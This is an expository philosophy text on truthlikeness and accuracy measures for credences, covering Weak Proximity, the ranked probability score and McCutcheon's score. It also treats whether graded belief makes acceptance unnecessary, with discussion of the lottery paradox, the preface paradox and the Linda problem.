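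This half of the proof needs an extra principle to show that "hot" is nearer to the truth than "dry". Both leave open "hot and dry", but "hot" also leaves open the truth, whereas "dry" also leaves open "cold and dry". Oddie assumes that replacing a possibility with a nearer one always brings a proposition closer to the truth. Strict Proximity is his name for this principle combined with Weak Proximity.

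Dropping the upper limit on penalties doesn't help much. If certainty in a falsehood gets an infinite penalty, as it does on the logarithmic score, nearly any weighting gives an infinite penalty to everyone who is certain of a false complete answer, however near that answer is to the truth. The one exception puts all the weight on "hot if and only if rainy" and its negation. That weighting gives no penalty to certainty in "cold and dry" but an infinite one to certainty in "hot and dry". Oddie doubts that a score that isn't a weighted sum could avoid the conflict, but he leaves the question open.

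### Mean distance and the ranked probability score

One measure satisfies Weak Proximity easily. It is the average distance of the possibilities from the truth, weighted by the person's credences:

$$D_t(P) = \sum_j P(C_j)\, d(C_j, t)$$

An average can't be smaller than the smallest number that goes into it, so moving all the credence to the nearest possibility never increases this mean distance.

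But mean distance isn't proper. For the forecaster with credences of 0.5 in hot and rainy weather, 0.2 in hot and dry, 0.2 in cold and rainy, and 0.1 in cold and dry, the four answers have expected distances of 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4. The forecaster therefore expects a mean distance of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.84 if they keep these credences, but only 0.60 if they become certain of hot and rainy weather. On this measure, people always expect to do best by becoming certain of whichever complete answer has the smallest expected distance.

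In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield (2022) gives an example of how odd this advice can be. Suppose your evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is one, and rules out every other number. Because seven is nearer to eight than one is, moving the 0.1 from "one" to "seven" would reduce your mean distance, by your original credences, from 1.26 to 0.78, even though you know there aren't seven planets.

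We can repair the measure by squaring. When the answers are numbers, the mean distance is the sum of a person's absolute errors about the statements "there is at most one", "there are at most two" and so on. If we square each error before adding, we get the ranked probability score, which meteorologists introduced in 1969:

$$R_t(P) = \sum_k \bigl(F(k) - v_t(k)\bigr)^2$$

Here *F*(*k*) is the credence that the number is at most *k*, and *v*ₜ(*k*) is 1 if that is true and 0 otherwise. This score is strictly proper. You would expect a penalty of 0.63 if you kept your credences about the planets and 0.69 if you moved the 0.1 to "seven". But if there are eight planets, moving it would have lowered your actual penalty from 0.07 to 0.01. The score therefore depends on how near your false possibilities are to the truth, but it doesn't give you a reason to believe something your evidence rules out.

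In *Scoring in Context*, Douven recommends the ranked probability score for questions whose answers are ordered. In his example, three teachers predict a student's grade, and the student gets a C.

| Teacher | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in C | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
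| Emma | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Frank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

(Douven divides the Brier penalties by three and the ranked scores by two, which doesn't affect the order.) David put most of his remaining credence on a B, which is nearly right, and only the ranked probability score puts him first. If A, B and C were candidates in an election, no false answer would be nearer the truth than another, and we would have no reason to prefer David's credences to Emma's.

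Oddie's theorem implies that the ranked probability score must violate Weak Proximity somewhere. It does so when a person's errors lie on both sides of the truth. Suppose there are three planets. Someone who is certain there are four is completely wrong about "at most three" and right about every other such statement, for a penalty of 1. Someone who divides their credence equally between two and four is off by 1/2 on both "at most two" and "at most three", for a penalty of 0.5. Both have a mean distance of 1 from the truth, so Weak Proximity doesn't allow the first penalty to be larger than the second. The principle holds if all the errors are on one side of the truth.

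The conflict comes from the correction that makes the score proper. The ranked probability score equals the mean distance from the truth minus half the mean distance that the person's own credences lead them to expect. The same is true of the Brier score for separate features, such as "hot" and "rainy". For the forecaster above, the correction is half of 0.84, or 0.42. If the weather is hot and rainy, the forecaster's mean distance is 0.60, so the corrected score is 0.18, which is 0.3² for the credence in heat plus 0.3² for the credence in rain. Someone who is certain expects a mean distance of zero and gets no deduction. The forecaster now expects a penalty of 0.84 − 0.42 = 0.42 from the present credences and still expects 0.60 from certainty, so the forecaster no longer has an incentive to exaggerate. But the deduction is larger for people who spread their credence over possibilities that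 are far apart, so they can receive a lower penalty than someone whose credences are nearer the truth.

### Is Weak Proximity too strong?

Oddie concludes that we can't yet rely on accuracy arguments for probabilism and conditionalization, because they depend on proper scores. Dunn and Schoenfield reject Weak Proximity instead. Dunn applies to Oddie's case the idea that it is a mistake to put too much credence in one particular falsehood. A forecaster who moves from an even spread over the three false answers to certainty in "hot and dry" becomes right about the heat but completely wrong about the rain. Dunn compares the even spread to suspending judgement among the three answers, which seems a smaller mistake than believing one of them outright.

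Schoenfield uses the planet example, in which one person is certain that there are four planets and another is divided between two and four. Both are equally near the truth, and neither gives it any credence. Weak Proximity therefore doesn't allow any other feature of their credences to make the divided person more accurate. We can value nearness without accepting that, just as we can value a low price and still care about other things when we buy something.

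This reply is convincing for the planets, because the divided person's average estimate is three, which is correct. It is less convincing for the weather. The forecaster with the even spread gives 1/3 of their credence to "cold and dry", which is wrong about everything, so they are further from the truth on average than the forecaster who is certain of "hot and dry". Yet the Brier score favours the even spread, even if we score only the separate features. Someone who accepts this must think that avoiding certainty matters more than being a third of an error closer to the truth on average.

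There may be a practical reason for thinking so. Suppose you will be offered a bet on a false statement, and every price for the bet is equally likely. If your credence in the statement is *x*, you will buy the bet at any price below *x* and lose what you paid, so your average loss is *x*²/2. Schoenfield takes this result from Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein. Now suppose there are three planets. If you are certain there are four, you lose 1/2 on average in bets about whether there are more than three. If you divide your credence equally between two and four, you lose an average of 1/8 on those bets and 1/8 on bets about whether there are fewer than three. This supports squaring the errors, though only for someone with no idea what bets they will face.

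In place of Weak Proximity, Schoenfield proposes a principle that holds more fixed. Suppose two people have the same credences, except that their credences in two possibilities are swapped. The person who gives the larger credence to the possibility nearer the truth should count as more accurate, provided that the further possibility contains all the errors of the nearer one and at least one more. For numbers, the condition is that both possibilities lie on the same side of the truth. The Brier score for separate features and the ranked probability score satisfy this principle, as does any other score for the same statements that meets Oddie's first two assumptions.

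The condition about sides can't be dropped. In a simplified version of one of Schoenfield's examples, there are three planets, and two people each have a credence of 0.8 in one planet and 0.1 in three. The first puts the remaining 0.1 on two planets and the second puts it on five. Five is further from the truth than two, but the first person gets the worse ranked probability score, 1.45 against 1.30. The first person has a credence of 0.9 that there are at most two planets, and because errors are squared, adding to an already large error raises the score a lot.

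Schoenfield shows what else we have to hold fixed. Take the statements the score uses, together with their negations, and consider a person's credences in the ones that are false. Their evenness is 1 minus the sum of their squares divided by the square of their sum. Since the sum of these credences is the mean distance, the score is

$$\text{penalty} = (1 - \text{evenness}) \times (\text{mean distance})^2.$$

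So if two people's errors are equally even, the one with the smaller mean distance has the smaller penalty. In the example, the evenness is 0.50 for the person who chose two and 0.60 for the person who chose five, and this difference outweighs the difference between their mean distances, 1.7 and 1.8. Evenness here describes the errors on the false statements we score. Both people have the same three credences in the possibilities themselves, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

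### Which statements should count?

These results depend on which statements are scored, and even a reasonable-looking choice can go wrong. Oddie considers scoring all the answers without gaps, such as "between five and eight planets". This ranks certainty in "hot and dry" above certainty in "cold and dry", as it should. But Schoenfield points out that numbers in the middle of the scale belong to more ranges than numbers at the ends, which distorts the score. Suppose there could be one to five planets, and there is one. Someone who is certain of four is wrong about nine of the fifteen possible ranges, while someone who is certain of five is wrong about only eight, though five is further from the truth. "At most" statements avoid this problem because the number of them on which two possibilities disagree equals the distance between those possibilities.

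Dunn lets the weights depend on our interests. Suppose it will be hot and rainy, and a forecaster has a credence of 0.1 in that and 0.3 in each of the three false combinations. The forecaster then learns that it won't be both cold and dry. The credences in "hot" and in "rainy" both rise from 0.4 to 0.57, so the forecaster has improved if those are the statements that matter. But the credence in "hot if and only if rainy", which is true, falls from 0.4 to 0.14, so the forecaster has got worse for someone who mainly wants to know whether heat and rain will come together.

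Schoenfield makes a similar point about guests at a party. If fifteen people come, a guess of fourteen is better than thirteen for putting out chairs. But if you are planning a game for pairs, you may care only whether the number is even, and then thirteen is better. Weights chosen in this way depend on your purpose, as Miller's argument showed truthlikeness itself does.

### Scoring people once we know the truth

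Fixed weights can't directly penalise credence in an answer according to its distance from the truth, because that distance depends on what the truth is. Douven considers scores that multiply each squared error about a complete answer by a weight that increases with the answer's distance from the truth. He proves that all such scores are improper.

David's grades illustrate the problem. Suppose the true grade always has a weight of 0.1, and the other two share 0.9 in proportion to their distance from it. With credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in A, B and C, David expects a penalty of 0.123, but he could reduce this to 0.118 by changing his credences to about 0.15, 0.55 and 0.31. His new credences would then recommend another change, and so on until he reached 1/12, 5/6 and 1/12. Emma and Frank would end up with exactly the same credences, although they started with different ones and nobody has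 learned anything about the student. (Douven's theorem says that these are the only credences at which the process can stop. That isn't quite right, since anyone who starts out certain of a grade expects no penalty and stays put.)

Douven agrees that it would be absurd to revise one's own credences in this way. But he argues that impropriety is harmless if we use the score only to judge people afterwards, without telling them about it beforehand. A television network hiring a weather forecaster, for instance, can apply an improper score to the candidates' old forecasts, because the candidates can no longer change them. This is a good defence of improper scores for hiring, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use accuracy to justify conditionalization, because that justification requires people to work out how accurate they expect to be.

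Mărginean also wants to set the weights after we have discovered the truth, and uses this idea to defend a single measure of credal and propositional accuracy against Oddie. Unlike Oddie, he scores only answers that exclude one another, such as the four complete answers, and does not require nearer answers to have more weight. He argues that overestimating an answer far from the truth is at least as bad as underestimating one near it.

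Dropping Oddie's requirement makes it possible to satisfy Weak Proximity. When the truth is "hot and rainy", Weak Proximity forces the weights of "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" to be zero, even among the four complete answers, but Oddie's requirement would still give them more weight than "cold and dry". Without that requirement, we can give positive weights to the truth and to "cold and dry" and none to the other two, as Mărginean does. Certainty in "hot and dry" then scores the same as an even division of credence between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Mărginean wants certainty to score strictly better, but Weak Proximity requires only a tie, and both are at a mean distance of 1 from the truth.

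Mărginean's weighted score is improper. If its two positive weights are equal, we can leave them out and add the squared error about the truth to the squared credence in its opposite. The forecaster with credences of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 expects a penalty of 0.508 for those credences, but only 0.488 for credences of 0.625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0, so the forecaster has a reason to lower the credence in cold and dry weather to 0 without any evidence against it. Mărginean's defence therefore blocks Oddie's proof but doesn't give us a proper score that satisfies Weak Proximity. Like Douven's weights, his are suitable for evaluating credences in retrospect.

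### McCutcheon's score

Schoenfield's results cover features and numbers, but leave open whether every set of possibilities has a suitable proper score. McCutcheon, in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, proves that every finite set does, provided only that the distances are symmetric and any two different possibilities are some distance apart.

His principle concerns two people, one of whom has shifted credence from one possibility to another that is nearer the truth. This person must count as more accurate if they give the truth some credence and have shifted no more than it would take to swap the two credences. The principle also applies when the two possibilities are equally far from the truth, but then the shift must be smaller than a swap, so that it makes the credences more even. It also covers several such shifts at once, between separate pairs of possibilities. Unlike Schoenfield's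 principle, it doesn't require the possibilities to be on the same side of the truth or to share any errors.

McCutcheon builds the score from logarithmic scores. For each pair of possibilities, it treats the two as one and takes the logarithmic penalty for the person's credence in whichever possibility then contains the truth. The total is a weighted sum of these penalties, with larger weights for closer pairs. Each penalty is proper, so the sum is too. When the truth is one of the merged pair, credence in the other counts as if it were credence in the truth. Credence in nearby possibilities therefore gets more partial credit than credence in distant ones.

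Suppose there are three possibilities in a line, one unit apart, and the first is true. With McCutcheon's suggested weight of 1/(1 + *d*), neighbours have a weight of 1/2 and the two ends have 1/3. The score for credences *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(p_1+p_2) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(p_1+p_3) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_1.$$

The last term comes from merging the two false possibilities, which leaves the truth on its own. The table compares four people who each have a credence of 0.4 in the truth.

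| Credences | Mean distance | Brier | Logarithmic | Ranked probability | McCutcheon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.916 | 0.40 | 0.740 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.916 | 0.45 | 0.755 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.916 | 0.52 | 0.788 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.916 | 0.36 | 0.764 |

The people in the first and third rows have swapped their credences in the false possibilities. Their Brier and logarithmic scores are the same, but McCutcheon's score is better for the one who gave more credence to the nearer possibility. The person in the last row put all of the remaining 0.6 on the nearer possibility, and does worse on McCutcheon's score than someone who divided it equally. The best division is 0.44 on the nearer possibility and 0.16 on the other, so this score also rewards some hedging. The ranked probability score doesn't reward hedging here, because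 both false possibilities are on the same side of the truth.

McCutcheon's score does better than the ranked probability score when the errors are on both sides. With the same weights, it gives the person who put 0.1 on two planets a penalty about 0.12 lower than it gives the person who put 0.1 on five, whereas the ranked probability score gave the first person the higher penalty.

The score's main limitation is that it is infinite for anyone who gives the truth no credence. With three or more possibilities, merging some pair always leaves the truth on its own, and the logarithmic penalty for giving it zero credence is infinite. The score therefore satisfies Weak Proximity trivially, since anyone whose credence is all on falsehoods has an infinite penalty both before and after moving it to the falsehood nearest the truth. It gives the same penalty to certainty in "hot and dry" as to certainty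 in "cold and dry", and the same to Kepler as to Copernicus if each was certain of his orbit. The theorem is most useful for people who give every possibility some credence.

McCutcheon ends by asking whether a bounded score, one with a largest possible penalty, could satisfy his principle for every finite set of possibilities. The ranked probability score is bounded and satisfies the principle for three equally spaced possibilities in a line. If the truth is at one end, shifting credence from the far end to the middle always lowers the penalty, and if the truth is in the middle, dividing the credence in the two ends more evenly always lowers it too. But the score violates the principle in the planet example, which has five possibilities, and nobody seems to have published an answer to the general question.

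## Does graded belief make acceptance unnecessary?

Accepting a proposition means taking it as one's answer outright. Measures of truthlikeness apply to the answer somebody gives, whereas credences can be scored without anyone accepting an answer. If credences can do everything that accepted answers do, we need to evaluate only credences, and the truthlikeness of a single proposition matters only as a step towards evaluating them.

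### The case against acceptance

Rudolf Carnap and Richard Jeffrey thought science could do without acceptance. Jeffrey's policy, radical probabilism, was "trying to make do with graded belief", a phrase quoted in Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio's *How to believe long conjunctions of beliefs*. One argument for this policy is that credences contain more information than a list of accepted propositions. A forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain and another with 0.99 might both accept that it will rain. Their credences determine what they would accept under any rule based on credence, but we can't recover the credences from what they accept.

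Decisions also seem to require only credences and utilities. Take the forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain, which will become 0.8 if the barometer is falling (credence 0.75) and 0.4 if it is rising. Suppose getting wet has a utility of −1 and carrying an umbrella has a utility of −0.5. Without looking at the barometer, the forecaster should carry the umbrella, since leaving it behind has an expected utility of −0.7. After looking, the forecaster should leave it behind if the barometer is rising, which raises the overall expected utility from −0.5 to 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.475. The forecaster can thus decide whether to look at the barometer, and what to do afterwards, without accepting that it will rain. The Ramsey–Good theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, shows more generally that looking at free evidence before choosing never has a lower expected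 utility than choosing at once.

Acceptance can even hinder decisions. Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses, because how probable a hypothesis must be before it is accepted depends on what people will do with it. A credence of 0.99 that a batch of vaccine is safe may be enough to test it on mice but not to give it to children. No single standard for accepting that the batch is safe would suit both decisions, but a scientist who reports the credence lets others make each one.

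The most natural rule for acceptance, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis, is to accept exactly those propositions whose credence reaches some threshold, such as 0.99. This rule also leads to the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. The credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so we accept that it will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. If we also accept whatever follows from what we accept, we accept that no ticket will win, although we know that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery produces the same paradox.

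Kyburg denied that we must accept the conjunction of things we accept. Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, instead denies that the odds alone justify believing that a ticket has lost. Bonzio and colleagues keep both the conjunction principle and the threshold, and ask how probable each claim must be for the conjunction to reach the threshold too. A conjunction's chance of being false is at most the sum of its parts' chances, so a credence of 0.999 in each of 100 claims guarantees a credence of at least 0.9 in their conjunction. With 1,000 claims, the same guarantee requires a credence of 0.9999 in each, which is too high for "ticket 1 will lose". Bonzio and colleagues call their position "quasi-dogmatism" because it allows us to believe only what is nearly certain. But on this view, whether we may accept a claim depends on how many others we consider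 with it, so an author who adds chapters to a book must become more certain of the claims in earlier chapters to keep accepting them.

### Accepting the answer expected to be closest

Defenders of acceptance point out that scientists assert theories. Newton published laws of motion, not a probability distribution over possible laws, and we call those laws close to the truth. In *Betting on Theories* (1993), Patrick Maher took acceptance to be the state of mind that a sincere assertion expresses. The Ramsey–Good theorem also doesn't explain everything scientists do, since they often collect evidence that nobody expects to affect a decision, as David Miller observed.

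In 1960 Carl Hempel suggested treating the acceptance of a theory as a decision with "epistemic" utilities, which reflect the aims of pure research and not the theory's practical uses. Suppose accepting a hypothesis gains us utility equal to the amount of its content if it is true, and loses us the same amount if it is false. The expected gain is then positive whenever the hypothesis's probability is above 1/2. Hempel thought this threshold far too lenient, and it leads back to the lottery paradox.

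Isaac Levi's *Gambling with Truth* (1967) avoids the lottery paradox by applying the test to complete answers. If *n* complete answers remain, Levi rejects those with a credence below *q*/*n*, where *q* is at most 1 and represents the inquirer's boldness, and accepts that the truth is among the rest. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 1/1,000 chance of winning, which is never below *q*/1,000, so we reject nothing and accept only that some ticket will win.

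Niiniluoto's rule is to accept the answer with the greatest expected truthlikeness, which is its closeness to each possible truth, averaged by credence. This differs sharply from accepting the most probable answer, which would favour the tautology because nothing is more probable. It can also differ from Levi's rule. In the example of the committee with one, nine or ten members (credences 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3), Niiniluoto's rule selects "nine". Levi's rule at its boldest selects "one", because it rejects answers with credence below 1/3 and does not depend on how close the answers are to one another.

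Niiniluoto's rule is more cautious on some measures than on others. Suppose a forecaster has independent credences of 0.51 in heat, rain and wind. On Tichý and Oddie's average measure, the rule seems rash, because it requires the forecaster to accept "hot, rainy and windy", which has a probability of only 0.13. The expected distance of that hypothesis from the truth is 1.47, slightly less than the tautology's 1.5.

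Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, allows more caution by adapting the score that counts a statement's true basic claims, subtracts the false ones and divides by the number of features, *n*. Each false claim now subtracts φ/*n* instead of 1/*n*, where φ is the weight we give to falsehood. Adding a claim with probability *p* changes the expected score by

$$\frac{p - \varphi(1-p)}{n},$$

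which is positive if *p* is greater than φ/(1 + φ). If φ is 1, the threshold is 1/2, the same as Hempel's. If φ is 9, the threshold is 0.9, and the forecaster accepts nothing about the weather. The evidence doesn't determine φ, any more than it determines Levi's *q*. Inquirers have to decide how much they mind being wrong.

### The preface and the lottery

David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. An author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

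Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, and the author has credence 0.95 in each. The probability that they are all true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, but the author should expect about 95 of them to be true. The table uses the average measure, with one unit of distance for each claim.

| Statement | Probability | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 claims are true | 0.006 | 5 |
| at least 90 of the claims are true | 0.989 | 13.9 |
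| at least one claim is false | 0.994 | 50 |
| tautology | 1 | 50 |

The author can expect only five errors in the book, even though the book as a whole is almost certainly false. The preface's admission that the book contains an error is almost certainly true, but it rules out just one of about 10³⁰ possibilities, so it is hardly more informative than a tautology.

Cevolani proves that a conjunction of basic claims has the greatest expected truthlikeness if it contains all and only the claims above the threshold. The author should therefore accept the whole book, unless φ is 19 or more. On this view the author accepts the book as the best available approximation to the truth. The author doesn't accept its negation, and merely acknowledges in the preface that the book may be false.

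*Probability, approximate truth, and truthlikeness* (Cevolani and Schurz 2017) combines the three notions in its title to explain the author's beliefs. A book with 95 correct claims out of 100 is approximately true, since most of what it asserts is right. But approximate truth doesn't depend on how much the book asserts. A pamphlet containing only the first claim has the same expected proportion of truths, 95 per cent, but its expected distance from the whole truth is 49.6, compared with 5 for the book.

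Hannes Leitgeb has proposed that by publishing the book, the author accepts only that the vast majority of its claims are true. If that means at least 90 of them, the statement has a probability of 0.989 and is consistent with the preface. Cevolani replies that such a statement isn't informative enough to be a good approximation to the truth. The average measure supports this reply, but Niiniluoto's min-sum measure doesn't. Leitgeb's statement is almost certainly true and leaves open only about 19 trillion of roughly 10³⁰ possibilities, so min-sum hardly penalises it. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, its expected distance is about 0.0001, while the book's is 0.033. So under Niiniluoto's rule with his own measure, the author should accept something like Leitgeb's statement instead of the book. Cevolani calls his solution fully general because we can define the rule for every kind of statement,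 but whether the rule favours the book depends on the measure.

For someone who talks only about credences, there is no paradox, because the author can consistently have credence 0.95 in each claim and 0.006 in their conjunction. Cevolani objects that this makes talk of belief meaningless. The author still has to decide which sentences to print, but can treat printing as an act, with utilities that reward true information and penalise errors. The calculation is the same as before, and it doesn't require a further mental state of accepting the book. If the author does have such a state, it shouldn't guide other decisions, because someone who took the whole book for granted would bet at terrible odds that no reviewer will find a mistake.

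D'Alfonso's *Truthlikeness and the Lottery Paradox via the Preface Paradox* (2018) extends Cevolani and Schurz's approach to the lottery, which is a harder test for expected truthlikeness. If the basic claims are "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on, each has a probability of 0.999, and Cevolani's theorem favours accepting them all. Together they amount to "no ticket will win", which we know is false. That statement is wrong about exactly one ticket, whereas "ticket 1 will win" is almost certainly wrong about two. Cevolani is willing to accept known falsehoods, and points out that scientists often do so when a theory is highly idealised. But scientists usually do this because they lack a better theory, and here we already know what is wrong with the statement. If we instead require accepted answers to be compatible with the evidence, every remaining answer, from "ticket 1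 will win" to "some ticket will win", has the same expected distance on the average measure, so the rule gives no guidance.

### Linda the bank teller

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, a fictional woman of 31 who was bright and outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because it implies the first, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

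Cevolani, Crupi and Festa, in *The whole truth about Linda*, suggest that people may be judging which description is closer to the whole truth about her. Suppose our credence is 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and, independently, 0.8 that she is a feminist. These are the results on the average measure:

| Statement | Probability | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| bank teller | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| bank teller and feminist | 0.04 | 1.15 |
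| tautology | 1 | 1.00 |
| feminist | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| feminist and not a bank teller | 0.76 | 0.25 |

The first two statements are both probably wrong about Linda's job, but the second is probably right about her politics. On this measure, adding "feminist" reduces the expected distance from the truth whenever the probability that she is a feminist is above 1/2. "Bank teller and feminist" still isn't worth accepting, since even the tautology has a smaller expected distance. Cevolani and colleagues offer expected truthlikeness as a possible explanation of the students' answers. They don't claim that the answers were correct, and they leave open whether the question was a fair test of judgements about probability.

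This explanation has a serious problem, because any probable detail should have the same effect. "Linda is a bank teller and owns a coat" has a smaller expected distance than "Linda is a bank teller", but the story about Linda gives us no reason to mention coats. Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori had already proposed a different explanation, that people judge how strongly the story confirms each statement. The story confirms "feminist" but not "owns a coat". In four studies published in 2013, Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo varied the probability of the added detail separately from how strongly the evidence confirmed it, and found that people's errors depended on confirmation.

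The defenders of the truthlikeness account had meanwhile revised it. Festa and Crupi (2012), in *A Verisimilitudinarian Analysis of the Linda Paradox*, introduce a truthlikeness-based kind of confirmation. We can measure it by how much the evidence raises a statement's expected truthlikeness:

$$ETL(A \mid e) - ETL(A)$$

Suppose that before reading the story we had credence 0.06 that Linda was a bank teller and 0.2 that she was a feminist. The story reduces the expected distance of "bank teller and feminist" from 1.74 to 1.15 and slightly raises the expected distance of "bank teller", from 1.44 to 1.45. The story doesn't change the probability that Linda owns a coat, so adding that claim no longer helps.

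The Informational Turn's *Truthlikeness Confirmation?* objects that ordinary confirmation already explains all this. The objection seems right for Linda, since the probability of "bank teller and feminist" rises from 0.012 to 0.04, while that of "bank teller" falls from 0.06 to 0.05. But The Informational Turn also shows that the two kinds of confirmation can conflict, because a hypothesis's probability and its expected distance from the truth can rise or fall together. Suppose we start with equal credences in the eight kinds of weather, then learn that it will be either hot, rainy and windy or else cold and dry. The probability of "hot, rainy and windy" rises from 1/8 to 1/3, but its expected distance also rises, from 1.5 to 1.67, because the other remaining possibilities are so unlike it. If we learn instead that it will be hot, rainy and still, the probability of "hot, rainy and windy"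 falls to zero, but its expected distance also falls, to 1.

Scientific evidence can also confirm a bolder statement more than a weaker one. In *A realist partner for Linda*, Kuipers (2012) argues that evidence can confirm a theory about unobservable things more than it confirms the theory's observational part, even though the observational part is more probable.

*Truthlikeness and the inclusion fallacy* (Cevolani, Coraci and De Benedetto, 2025) uses expected truthlikeness to defend a similar habit of thought. People who are told that robins have an ulnar artery find this a better argument that all birds have one than that all penguins do, although all penguins are birds. In a model with robins, sparrows, penguins and four features, the conclusion about all birds has greater expected truthlikeness than the one about penguins if the credence that sparrows have the artery is above 1/5. With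 *k* features, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1). This defence may justify too much, because if we described birds by 99 features, we should prefer the generalisation to all birds even when we were 98 per cent sure that sparrows were an exception.

### What remains without acceptance

Someone who gives up acceptance can still use most of the theory of truthlikeness. Given credences in the complete answers and a measure of distance, they can rank hypotheses by expected closeness to the truth without accepting the top one, just as a bettor can rank horses without believing that the favourite will win.

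Credences can also get closer to the truth when the accepted answer doesn't. Suppose the weather will be hot and rainy, and a forecaster has credence 0.5 in that, 0.2 in hot and dry, 0.2 in cold and rainy, and 0.1 in cold and dry. The forecaster then learns that it won't be both cold and dry, and the credences become 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 0. On the average measure, the best answer to accept is "hot and rainy" both before and after, so the accepted answer is no closer to the truth. But the possibilities' average distance from the truth, weighted by credence, has fallen from 0.60 to 0.44.

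To count this as progress, we need a score for how near a whole spread of credence is to the truth. The mean distance just used is improper as a score because it gives people a reason to move all their credence to a single answer, the same one that Niiniluoto's rule selects on the average measure. Accepting that answer does little harm, because an inquirer can assert "hot and rainy" while keeping a credence of 0.5 in it for betting and learning from evidence. But someone who moved all their credence to "hot and rainy" could never recover by conditionalization if the day turned out cold.

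Inquirers who keep both acceptance and credences can therefore use a simple distance for their answers and a proper score for their credences. Those who give up acceptance need one score for both purposes, so they must tolerate the drawbacks of a proper score, such as the extra credit that the ranked probability score sometimes gives for hedging, or McCutcheon's infinite penalties.
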